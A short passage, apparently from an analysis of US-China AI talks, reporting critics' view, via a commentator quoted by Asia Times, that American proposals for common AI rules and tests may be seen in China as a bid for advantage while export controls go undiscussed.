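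Some critics see the talks as part of the competition. One commentator quoted by Asia Times in July argued that Washington was using them to promote global AI rules that would keep other countries behind, while refusing to discuss the export controls that mattered most to China. If Chinese officials share that view, they may see an American proposal for common tests as an attempt to gain an advantage, even if the tests would be useful.
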